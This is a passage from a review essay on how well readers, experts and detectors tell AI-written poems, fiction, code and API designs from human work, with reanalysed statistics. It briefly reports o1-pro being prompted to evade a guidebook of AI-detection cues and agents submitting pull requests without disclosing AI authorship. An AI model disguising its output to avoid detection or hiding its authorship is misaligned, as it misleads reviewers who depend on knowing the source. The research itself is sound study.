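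In a second experiment by Porter and Machery, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities. Of these, 230 were told nothing about who wrote the poems, and after rating each one they guessed whether it was by a person or AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. The 230 readers called 61% of the AI poems human but only 55% of the human poems, which is slightly worse than chance (d′ of about −0.15). They also rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

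On that slope, the AI poems' lead of 1.12 points should have made readers call them human about 13 percentage points more often, but the actual difference was 6 percentage points. Readers may therefore have picked up some faint sign of who wrote the poems, which their liking for ChatGPT's verse outweighed. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten poems and assumes that liking works the same way between poems as it does between readers of one poem.

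Beliefs about who wrote a poem may also affect how much readers like it. In Porter and Machery's study, people rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that they were by named poets than when told that an AI program had written them. Readers who were told nothing rated the poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI-written. Perhaps they guessed the author while reading and rated the poem accordingly, or perhaps they liked a poem first and then guessed that a human wrote it. Chen and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

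Marklová and colleagues got almost the same score in Czech with a newer model. They cut sixteen poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write another stanza for each, and showed readers either that stanza or the real one. Their 126 readers were right 45.8% of the time, and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to identify its author correctly. A literary background made no difference, but only nine of the readers had an advanced or professional one. Accuracy was also about 45% in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, a July 2026 survey with three AI poems for each human one.

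### A rule about stanza and rhyme

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the word "indistinguishable" in Porter and Machery's title. He based his reply on the poems, not on the readers.

Davis classified the fifty ChatGPT poems by form, leaving out one "Chaucer" poem in which ChatGPT had copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, five were sonnets in Shakespeare's form, two were single couplets, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. All but six rhymed in one of two simple patterns, either neighbouring lines (AABB) or alternate lines (ABAB). ChatGPT wrote this way whichever poet it was imitating. Its Walt Whitman poems rhyme, for example, though Whitman is famous for mostly unrhymed verse.

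Davis turned this into a rule that classifies a poem as AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and as human otherwise. The rule correctly classifies 87.8% of the ChatGPT poems and 88% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. When Davis tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems, it classified 85% of them correctly.

Davis concludes that the poems are easy to tell apart, but that the readers had the wrong idea of what AI verse, and probably human verse, looks like. Similarly, a simple statistical model sorted the short-story answers far better than people did. On this evidence, the 46.6% figure reflects the readers' expectations more than how well ChatGPT writes poems.

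Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems it sorts, and the anthology contains no AI poems, so it can only test how often the rule wrongly flags a human one. The rule is useless for Shakespeare because all five of his poems in the study were sonnets, and so were ChatGPT's five imitations. A reader assigned to Shakespeare who followed the rule would have called all ten AI and scored 50%. For the other nine poets, it wrongly flagged only one of 45 human poems. Davis suggests that popular poets such as Longfellow, Kipling or Frost might have pleased the readers more. That may well be true, but the rule would have done worse on them because they also wrote many rhymed four-line stanzas.

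Davis also expects that readers would score very high if they first saw five examples of each kind. Nobody seems to have tried this with these poems. In the earlier Czech experiment with short passages, feedback helped readers only modestly. But rhyme and stanza are easier to notice than anything in those passages, so the gain with the poems might be much larger.

The reply leaves much of the original result intact. More than 1,600 people read poems that differ in an obvious way and did not use the difference to tell them apart, and as far as anyone can tell they would do the same with AI verse online. They also liked the AI poems better, and Davis thinks Porter and Machery's explanation of this is "clearly right". Davis calls it "close to being an objective truth" that the real Whitman poem is better than the imitation, but allows that a reader may reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow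 one.

Readers judged unsigned poems badly long before chatbots existed. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. George Orwell wrote that some praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell considered bombast, and others were cold or contemptuous about a sonnet by John Donne. Those students presumably knew more about poetry than most of Porter and Machery's readers.

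### Two poets and one pair of poems

Poets have also taken such a test, but only two of them, on one pair of poems. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) is by a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also publishes poetry. Holyoak spent three and a half months writing an 18-line poem prompted by a line from a television series, in which a dying prince searches the ashes of his mistakes for "a few golden specks of happiness". The day after finishing it, he gave GPT-5 the same line and asked for an 18-line poem, which began to appear about fifteen seconds later.

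Holyoak sent both poems, unlabeled, to a senior poet and critic and to a young prize-winning poet, and asked them to compare the two and say which an AI had written. Both preferred Holyoak's and correctly identified GPT-5's. The younger judge found the AI poem "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the senior judge called it "a closed system of platitudes". Both pointed out that the human poem had more varied stanzas. Holyoak's alternates formal, rhymed stanzas with bare three-line fragments, while GPT-5's has four rhymed quatrains and a couplet, nearly the form that Davis's rule uses to detect the output of a model several years older.

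Two correct answers are weak evidence. Two people tossing coins would both be right one time in four, and a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 16% to 100%. The answers are also not independent, since both depend on the same pair of poems. If GPT-5 had written something odder that day, or Holyoak something plainer, both judges might have been wrong. Holyoak does not say whether either judge knew his earlier verse. He also chose the pair, wrote one of the two poems and firmly believes that AI systems have no self to express, though he asked outside judges because he was "doubtless biased".

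Holyoak points out that the two poets and Porter and Machery's readers all took the poem they liked for the human one. This led the poets to the right answer because they liked complexity, and the general readers to the wrong one because they liked simplicity.

Chen and colleagues' data fit this idea. Among the 230 readers who guessed sources, those who write poetry were 13.2 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it, if anything a slightly larger effect than in the whole group. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. Those who described art as their job or greatest passion, and themselves as experts, were more accurate than people who knew nothing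 about art (67% against 59%), but they leaned just as much towards calling their favourites human. Expertise in these cases doesn't seem to remove the habit of judging what one likes to be human. It may only change what people like, and so whether the habit leads them to the right answer.

### A coached model and eighteen chosen poems

An Israeli study tested better-educated readers on better AI poems. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) describe a seven-month poetry workshop that two of them ran for GPT-4 in Hebrew. In each of fourteen two-hour sessions, they introduced a principle, such as avoiding clichés, had the model write poems that applied it, criticised the poems and asked for revisions. The model's weights did not change. The model generated the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher later brought out a book of its poems. It did not learn to use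 regular rhyme and metre in the workshop, so it wrote free verse, and Davis's rule would not have helped readers identify its poems.

The researchers asked the coached model for 30 poems, chose 20, and lost two to recording problems. They compared the remaining 18 with 20 poems by well-known Israeli poets. Fifty humanities students and graduates each read and listened to three AI poems and three human ones, and labelled each poem as human or machine.

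| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Human poems | 81 (54%) | 69 (46%) |
| AI poems | 78 (52%) | 72 (48%) |

That is a d′ of 0.05, or almost no ability to tell AI work from human work. But 300 judgments are too few to rule out a modest ability. Tohar and colleagues give a 95% interval of about −10 to +15 percentage points for the difference between the two rows. The upper end corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, which is higher than the urologists' d′ for abstracts.

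Tohar and colleagues describe this as an evaluation by experts, but the participants came from a commercial survey panel and had to be humanities students or graduates, who need not have studied poetry. They were probably better readers than Porter and Machery's participants, but nobody tested whether they could tell a good poem from a bad one. Very few can have recognised the human poems, which were by some of the country's leading poets, because a reader who knew a poem would have labelled it correctly.

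The selection of the poems also matters. When researchers discard some of a model's output before the test, the judges see a better sample than the model normally produces, and the score no longer describes the model alone. Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. If somebody keeps only the share p of the AI poems that seem least like AI, the average impression of AI-ness falls by

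$$\frac{\varphi(z(p))}{p}$$

standard deviations, where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For 18 poems out of 30, p is 0.6 and the fall is about 0.64. So a model whose poems had a d′ of 0.64 could appear to have a d′ of zero. Keeping only the best tenth of a large batch would lower the average by about 1.75, more than enough to hide a difference as large as the one the physicists noticed between AI and human proposals.

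These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the person choosing sees the poems exactly as the later judges will, and that all the variation in impressions comes from the poems rather than the judges' moods. Tohar and colleagues chose poems to remove near-duplicates and cover more topics, and did not say that they picked the best ones. But even this selection would help the model, because repetition is one sign of AI writing, and a reader who saw two nearly identical poems among six would have had a strong clue. Two of the three researchers had also spent seven months coaching the model, and if they did the choosing, it would have been hard for them to ignore which poems were good.

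In an earlier study, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink compared AI poems with and without human selection, partly to test the effect of keeping a human "in the loop" (*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)*, 2021). They used GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reports that readers had serious trouble identifying the poems with human involvement, and Marklová and colleagues describe the differences between the two sets as small. Marklová and colleagues also review a Japanese study in which readers could not tell human from AI haiku and gave the highest marks for beauty to AI haiku with human involvement.

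Selecting the best AI poems for a test can be fair, because published human poems have been selected too. Poets throw away drafts, and editors reject most of what poets send them, so a published poem has survived more selection than anything in these studies. A test that compares a chatbot's first output with a poem by Eliot therefore favors the human poet. Whether to select the AI poems depends on what the test is meant to measure. Porter and Machery, who kept the first five poems, measured what ChatGPT-3.5 does on its own. Tohar and colleagues measured what two teachers can get out of GPT-4 with 28 hours of teaching and some choosing. Their result is good evidence about that combination, but little evidence about what GPT-4 writes when somebody simply asks it for a poem.

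### Trained writers and general readers on the same prose

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, note a similar split among readers of short fiction. Ordinary readers often rate AI stories as highly as human ones or higher, while critics and literary professionals consistently prefer the human ones. To find out why, they combined five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer.

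The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, went by surface features such as readability and richness of vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how the themes developed and how the mood changed through the story. That would explain the conflicting results, but no dataset included both lay readers and critics. The critics had read *New Yorker* stories and a Spanish novelist's film synopses, while the lay readers had read other synopses and short texts rated by crowdworkers. The two groups may differ partly because they read different texts.

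Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reader the same pairs of texts. Their experts were 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing, and their general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

The writers first wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 famous authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage side by side and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two was closer to it in style. The writers never judged their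 own work.

The study measured readers' preferences. Nobody asked them which passage came from an AI, so the results don't show how often they could identify it correctly. A consistent preference still shows that readers noticed some difference.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for the writers' judgments of prompted AI on quality, and describe it as roughly an eight-fold preference for the human text. But the writers chose the human passage only a little under three times as often as the AI one. The ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, which are the inverse of the first, so it equals the square of the odds that the AI passage wins. The table converts all the odds ratios to the share of choices that went to the AI. For the models with extra training, described below, the converted shares match those that Chakrabarty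 and colleagues give.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI chosen | AI trained on the author chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| 28 trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| 516 general readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

When the AI was prompted, the writers clearly preferred the human passages for quality, while the general readers mildly preferred the AI's. The general readers were split evenly on style, although they could see the original.

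The writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. Fleiss' κ, the measure of agreement that the urology study used, was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style among the writers, but 0.08 and 0.10 among the general readers. On quality, two writers chose the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%, barely above the 50% expected from random choices. The general readers' average is precise because there were so many of them, but they often disagreed. Some may not have been paying much attention, though Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and made everybody explain their choices.

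The writers' agreement could come from skill, or from having learned the same taste in similar programmes. Their answers on style are evidence of skill, because they agreed most about resemblance to an original, which is closer to a matter of fact than quality is. But the same 28 people also wrote all the human passages. They knew the assignment from the inside, and some may have recognised a classmate's style or felt loyal to human work. If loyalty had driven their choices, though, they should have kept choosing the human passages in the second half of the study, and they did not.

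### Training a model on one author's books

For the second half, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a narrow set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and they then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training. The median cost was $81 per author.

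The writers now chose the AI passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, though they had previously chosen the human passage for quality three quarters of the time. Their agreement on quality also rose, to a κ of 0.67, so they were not just becoming unsure which passage was better. The general readers, who had already leaned towards AI on quality, leaned further.

The size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% interval for the writers' 58% runs from about 52% to 63%, and it rests on only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. The comparison was also uneven, because the models had trained on everything the imitated author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 samples. Writers also don't usually train to imitate somebody else, so beating them at 450-word imitations doesn't show that a model could beat them at writing their own stories.

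The researchers also did some selecting here, but much less than in the poetry workshop. They regenerated a passage if it copied phrases from the author or left out part of the content, which they say was rare, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward wording. Neither step involved choosing the best of several passages, so they are unlikely to explain a swing of 30 to 45 percentage points.

A better explanation is that the extra training removed habits the writers disliked. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The higher a prompted passage's AI score from Pangram, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for part of this link. The link was much weaker among general readers. After fine-tuning, the link mostly disappeared.

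A test of Korean poetry with a newer model gave a similar result. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one poem by a person, one by GPT-5.2 with plain instructions, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on form. A poem earned two points for first place and one for second. The human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge out of a possible 80, the guided poems 45.0 and the plain ones 26.2. The difference between the human and guided poems was not statistically significant, but a test with five judges and 40 sets could have missed a real difference.

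If Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers had followed the habit Holyoak describes and attributed the passage they thought worse written to AI, the writers would have been right about 73% of the time with prompted AI and 42% with fine-tuned AI, and the general readers 43% and 30%. These figures are hypothetical because nobody asked the readers to identify the AI passage, and readers who know they are looking for AI writing may use other clues. The closest thing to such a test that Chakrabarty and colleagues mention is an article in *The New Yorker*, in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned AI imitations from human writing.

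## Software engineers judging code

Code is a useful test case because researchers can ask developers whether a person or an AI wrote a program, and separately run it to see whether it returns the right answer. In most of the earlier studies, researchers could check one judge's impression only against another's.

### Forty functions from 2023

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested developers while building an automatic detector. They collected functions, short pieces of a program that each do one job, from open-source projects on GitHub, along with the developers' short descriptions of what each function does. They gave the descriptions to ChatGPT's April 2023 model (GPT-3.5) and asked it to write a function for each. They then randomly picked 10 ChatGPT functions and 10 human ones in Python, and the same numbers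 in Java. They deleted all comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for other readers.

The judges were software developers with three to five years' experience, 21 for Python and 23 for Java. Each labelled 20 functions "ChatGPT" or "Human". They were right 50% of the time in Python and 49.75% in Java. The published error rates correspond to these counts for the two groups together:

| | Labelled "ChatGPT" | Labelled "Human" |
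|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT functions | 181 (41.1%) | 259 (58.9%) |
| Human functions | 183 (41.6%) | 257 (58.4%) |

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are almost identical, so d′ is about −0.01. The criterion c is about +0.2, which means the developers leaned mildly towards answering "human". Treating the 880 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval for d′ of about −0.18 to +0.16. These developers therefore had at most a slight ability to tell which of the 40 functions were written by AI.

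The developers' reasons mostly concerned coding style (18 mentions) and the logic of the code (15), with five mentions of intuition. One developer said that ChatGPT's variable names were longer than a person's, and several said that its functions did simpler things. Xu and colleagues found similar differences across their whole collection of about 500,000 pairs. ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 8 lines and the human ones 14, while its function names averaged 18 characters and the human ones 14. The developers named real differences but still scored at chance. A difference in averages is little help in judging a single function, because plenty of human functions are presumably short and clearly named too.

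The design also favoured ChatGPT in two ways. Xu and colleagues excluded its failed, empty or incomplete replies, which made up 14% of the total in Python and 19% in Java. They also deleted the comments, which removed an obvious clue. In about 14% of the cases they inspected, ChatGPT had written only the skeleton of a function, with a comment such as "replace with your implementation" in place of the working code. Without the comment, a skeleton can look like a short finished function. At that rate, one or two of the ten ChatGPT functions in each questionnaire would not have performed the required task, even if the developers thought a human had written them.

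### Classifiers that learned the style

Xu and colleagues trained their detector on 80% of the collection and tested it on unseen code. With comments deleted, it correctly classified 97.3% of the Python functions and 96.4% of the Java ones. They also gave GPT-4 100 functions in each language, with no labelled examples. It called nearly all of them human and scored 52% and 50%, much like the developers. Neither GPT-4 nor the developers had the hundreds of thousands of labelled functions that the detector had learned from.

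Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024), in *Is This You, LLM?*, tested whether a single classifier could tell AI code from human code in ten programming languages. It was right 84.1% of the time on average. The human code came from a July 2022 copy of a website where volunteers post solutions to standard tasks, so it predates ChatGPT. StarCoder2, an open model, produced the AI code by translating human solutions from one language into another.

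These scores are for detectors tested on the same model they were trained on. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) notes that researchers usually test detectors on a fixed set of code generators, so it is unclear how well they work on newer ones.

### Student programs

Judges did much better with student work. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants read 32 solutions to four assignments from introductory programming courses. They caught 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students', a d′ of about 1.3, and more experienced graders did better. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers graded 50 student and 50 AI submissions for a university physics course, without names, and guessed the author of each. They were right 85.3% of the time, a d′ of about 2 if they had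 no bias toward either answer.

The AI models were of roughly the same generation as the one Xu and colleagues studied, so differences in AI quality don't explain the gap. A whole assignment gives a judge more evidence than an eight-line function. Beginners' code probably looks less like a chatbot's than professional code does, and an instructor who has read dozens of answers to the same exercise knows what students usually write. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

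These results are now out of date. AI agents in 2026 make changes that span many files of a large project, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which developers guess whether a human or an AI made such changes. The most recent study with a guessing task is about software design.

### Sixteen experts and one AI design

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can make of another, and an API specification describes those requests and the information each must carry. In *The Perfection Paradox* (Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts in API design each reviewed three specifications for a children's social media platform. Professional software engineers wrote two of them, and GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained further on Google's own API design rules, wrote the third. The experts did not know which was which. They rated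 each specification from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, gave written reasons, and then said which one they thought the AI had written.

Three of the 16 experts were right (19%). Each chose from three specifications, so 16 guessers would average 5.3 correct answers and would get three or fewer right about one time in six. The two-sided p-value is about 0.29. Ahmad and colleagues call the result "significantly below chance" and give a p-value of 0.009. If each expert had chosen between two specifications, chance would be 50%, and an exact binomial test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

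The result is consistent with guessing, and it doesn't show that the experts misread a real difference, as Dr. CaBot's judges did. The 95% interval for the true share of such experts who would spot this specification runs from about 4% to 46%, so the share is probably less than half.

The result is much weaker evidence about AI specifications in general, because all 16 experts judged the same one. If one of the two human designs had an odd feature that people associate with chatbots, it would have drawn most of the votes however many experts took part. A second scenario with new designs would have been more informative than more judges.

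Several experts who mistook the AI's design for a person's said its consistency and coverage of unusual cases were signs of an experienced engineer. One said it read "like someone determined not to repeat mistakes." The few who identified it as AI work cited much the same quality, calling it "too elegant" or "algorithmically perfect," and said it lacked the compromises that engineers make in practice. The physicists who judged research proposals disagreed in the same way about what tidiness indicated.

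The experts also rated the AI's specification above both human ones on ten of the eleven qualities, and it tied with one of them on the eleventh. They gave it 3.19 out of 5 for meeting the requirements, compared with 2.00 and 2.31 for the human specifications. The training partly explains these ratings, since consistency was one of the qualities and the model had learned a rulebook about consistency. The AI's design still had serious gaps. Parents could not block categories of content or limit which accounts their children followed, although the platform was supposed to let them monitor their children. An expert on financial software objected that the design put all interactions between users through a single request, even though different interactions place quite different demands on the system behind it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the polish made such faults harder to notice, because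 reviewers are used to treating sloppy details as an early warning.

### Running the code

Engineers can test a finished program, whereas they have to rely on judgment when reviewing a specification. They usually do this by writing tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The results don't depend on who wrote the code.

Xu and colleagues print a pair of functions with a difference that a reader can miss. Both look up a port number (an address that a server listens on) by trying three settings in turn. The developer's version returns the number as text, while ChatGPT's neater version returns it as an integer. Each looks fine alone, but in Java any other part of the project that expects text would not compile with ChatGPT's version. A developer guessing who wrote each function would have no reason to care about this, but a single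 test would reveal it.

Reading code is a poor substitute for running it, even when people are looking for mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers checked AI-written assertions, lines that state what must be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6, and were about equally confident in both cases.

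OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers often write a software test to check one particular change, so the test can reject a different solution that also works. Software tests can also pass code that developers would not want to maintain.

### Measured differences in quality

Researchers can measure some of what tests leave out by using programs that scan code for known kinds of mistake. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, used such programs to compare 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions in Python, Java and C. The AI functions were roughly half as long and had about half as many branches. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security problems than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers must manage memory by hand, the human code had more of the severe problems.

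Improta and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. The researchers had picked tasks that tend to produce mistakes, so the rates on ordinary work should be lower. The models in the main comparison worked only from a description, without the rest of the project, which may be one reason their functions were so short.

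Developers' d′ can therefore be near zero even when the human and AI code differ greatly. Xu and colleagues also used short functions from GitHub, paired with AI versions written from the same descriptions.

### Asking the maintainer

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide whether to accept a proposed change (a "pull request"). They consider its correctness and style, and whether they are willing to look after the code for years. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers where each change came from. This was close to a blind test on whole changes, though small ones, as the human changes averaged about 17 lines. About nine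 in ten of the AI changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. METR left the others out of its main analysis and used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, which the tests rarely did.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had once been merged. METR therefore used 68% as the baseline, and by that measure about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or did not properly fix the problem. METR warns against treating this as a fair comparison of AI and humans, since each model had one attempt and the human developers had usually revised their work after feedback.

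*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, is a benchmark based on whether maintainers would merge a change, and it can score new models without a new panel. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what a change must do before they would merge it. In its original announcement of FrontierCode, Cognition describes grading changes against these criteria with tests, scoring guides and other automatic checks. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted sum.

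| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |

The top score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Cognition published the others in October 2026. Because of the weighting, 49.1% does not mean a maintainer would merge 49.1% of the changes. It also does not mean Fable 5.2 is half as good as a human developer, since Cognition's results list only AI models. Human work would probably lose marks too, because the reference answer differs from the change the project had accepted in 80% of the tasks, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the accepted versions.

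Still, a score like this is far more useful for judging capability than the 50% from the developers' guesses, because it separates models that all write plausible code, and the criteria show what went wrong.

### What guessing the source adds

METR could have checked the blinding in its study by asking the maintainers after each review to guess whether the change was AI or human work. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some AI changes by their style, and some human ones because those changes were already part of the project. If the maintainers recognised many and were harder on AI work, the measured gap between human and AI changes would be too large.

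Reviewers do not treat AI-written and human-written code alike. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined real pull requests for infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of those written by humans, 76.3% of those openly labelled as an AI agent's and 87.4% of those that an agent wrote without saying so. These rates compare changes across different projects, but within the same project, and after allowing for size and date, changes by undisclosed agents were 4 percentage points less likely than human ones to be merged, and changes by disclosed agents 10 points less likely. The label may account for the extra 6 points, though the disclosed agents may also have proposed different kinds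 of change.

Knowing the source can also help a reviewer decide what to look for, since AI and human code tend to contain different mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest giving extra scrutiny to changes that are probably AI-written. The developers in their study could not have identified these changes, so a project that wants to do this would do better to require disclosure of AI use.

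## Domain specialists compared with frequent users of language models

The developers who could not pick out ChatGPT's functions had years of experience with code, and the orthopaedic surgeons who did worse than chance knew their field's papers well. Researchers choose such judges for their knowledge of the subject, but telling AI work from human work may depend more on having read a lot of AI text, which a surgeon in 2023 had probably not done. Several studies bear on which kind of experience helps, but none has had specialists and frequent users of language models judge the same specialist texts.

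### Five people who edit AI text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. They had a model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Judges read the 300 articles one at a time, in five batches of 60, without titles or feedback. They labelled each article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their reasons.

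GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. In the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote the last two batches. For the fifth, the researchers paid the judges to list the cues they relied on, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader holding the guidebook would not recognize as AI-written.

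Russell and colleagues first had five freelancers judge a batch of articles. Four of them never used language models, or did not use them for writing. These four labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who used language models for writing every day and edited their output, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited more people like the fifth and ended up with five judges who read all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, which o1-pro had written.

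| Judge | Work | Use of language models | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate, last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editor and writer | Daily | 96.7% | 6.7% | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | Editor and proofreader | Weekly | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.4 | 87% |
| 3 | Copyeditor | Daily | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0% |
| 4 | Content writer | Weekly | 97.3% | 6.0% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 5 | Language teacher | Weekly | 93.3% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 93% |

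The five judges made only one error in 300 when their answers were combined by majority vote. Individually, they were right 91% of the time on average, with a range from 79% to 96%, and this average is the fairer figure to compare with the individual rates in other studies. Voting helped because the judges mostly made different mistakes. It would not have helped judges who were guessing, since a majority of five guessers is still right only half the time.

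The recruitment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that anybody who often writes with ChatGPT has this ability. The researchers tried out ten new people, all of whom used language models often, had edited AI text and had a background in editing or writing. Five of them passed a trial by correctly judging at least four of five articles, most of which the original judges had got wrong. Four of those five then scored at least 90% on the first batch and joined the original freelancer on the panel, so five of the eleven frequent users made it. Some of those rejected may also have been good judges, since someone who is right 80% of the time would fail a five-article trial about one time in four.

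Choosing judges by their score on the first batch inflates their result on that batch. On the other four batches, which don't have this problem, the five judges had an average hit rate of 86% and an average false-alarm rate of 6%. So these five are very good at telling AI work from human work, but nobody knows how common that ability is among frequent users.

Of the four weak judges, one used language models every day but worked in finance and operations. The other three worked with words, as a writer, an editor and transcriber, and an English tutor and copywriter, but had used chatbots a few times at most. Neither daily use nor a writing job seems to have been enough on its own to make someone a strong judge. Four people are far too few to prove this, but it makes sense that people who repair AI prose for a living learn what is wrong with it.

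### What the good judges looked at

Russell and colleagues sorted the five judges' 1,500 explanations into categories, which could overlap. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, usually words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including lists of exactly three things and the pattern "not only … but also". Grammar (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%) followed. Several judges noticed that every person quoted in an AI article spoke in the same formal way.

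The four weak judges considered many of the same features as the strong judges but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the strong judges knew which words to look for. They attributed run-on sentences to AI, although people write more of them. They also thought a neutral tone was a sign of AI, so they mislabelled a good deal of ordinary journalism.

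Some of the best cues were trivial, such as the names "Emily" and "Sarah". At least one of them appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles, but only judge 1 used this cue. Other judges went by grammar, the flow of the argument or whether quotations sounded natural, which is probably why the judges seldom made the same mistakes. Such cues also led judges to flag human articles as AI-generated. Half of the explanations for those errors mentioned sentence structure, because journalists also write lists of three.

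Knowledge of how language models write can go out of date, as it did for Judge 3. This copyeditor caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of 30 by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. The judge took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Daily use of ChatGPT did not prevent these mistakes, and the judge's confidence in a rule that had worked before may have made them worse.

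The judges mentioned factual mistakes in only 7% of their explanations. The articles were for general readers, so the judges had little specialist knowledge to apply. Facts might count for more in a technical field.

### Physicians, humanities scholars and families

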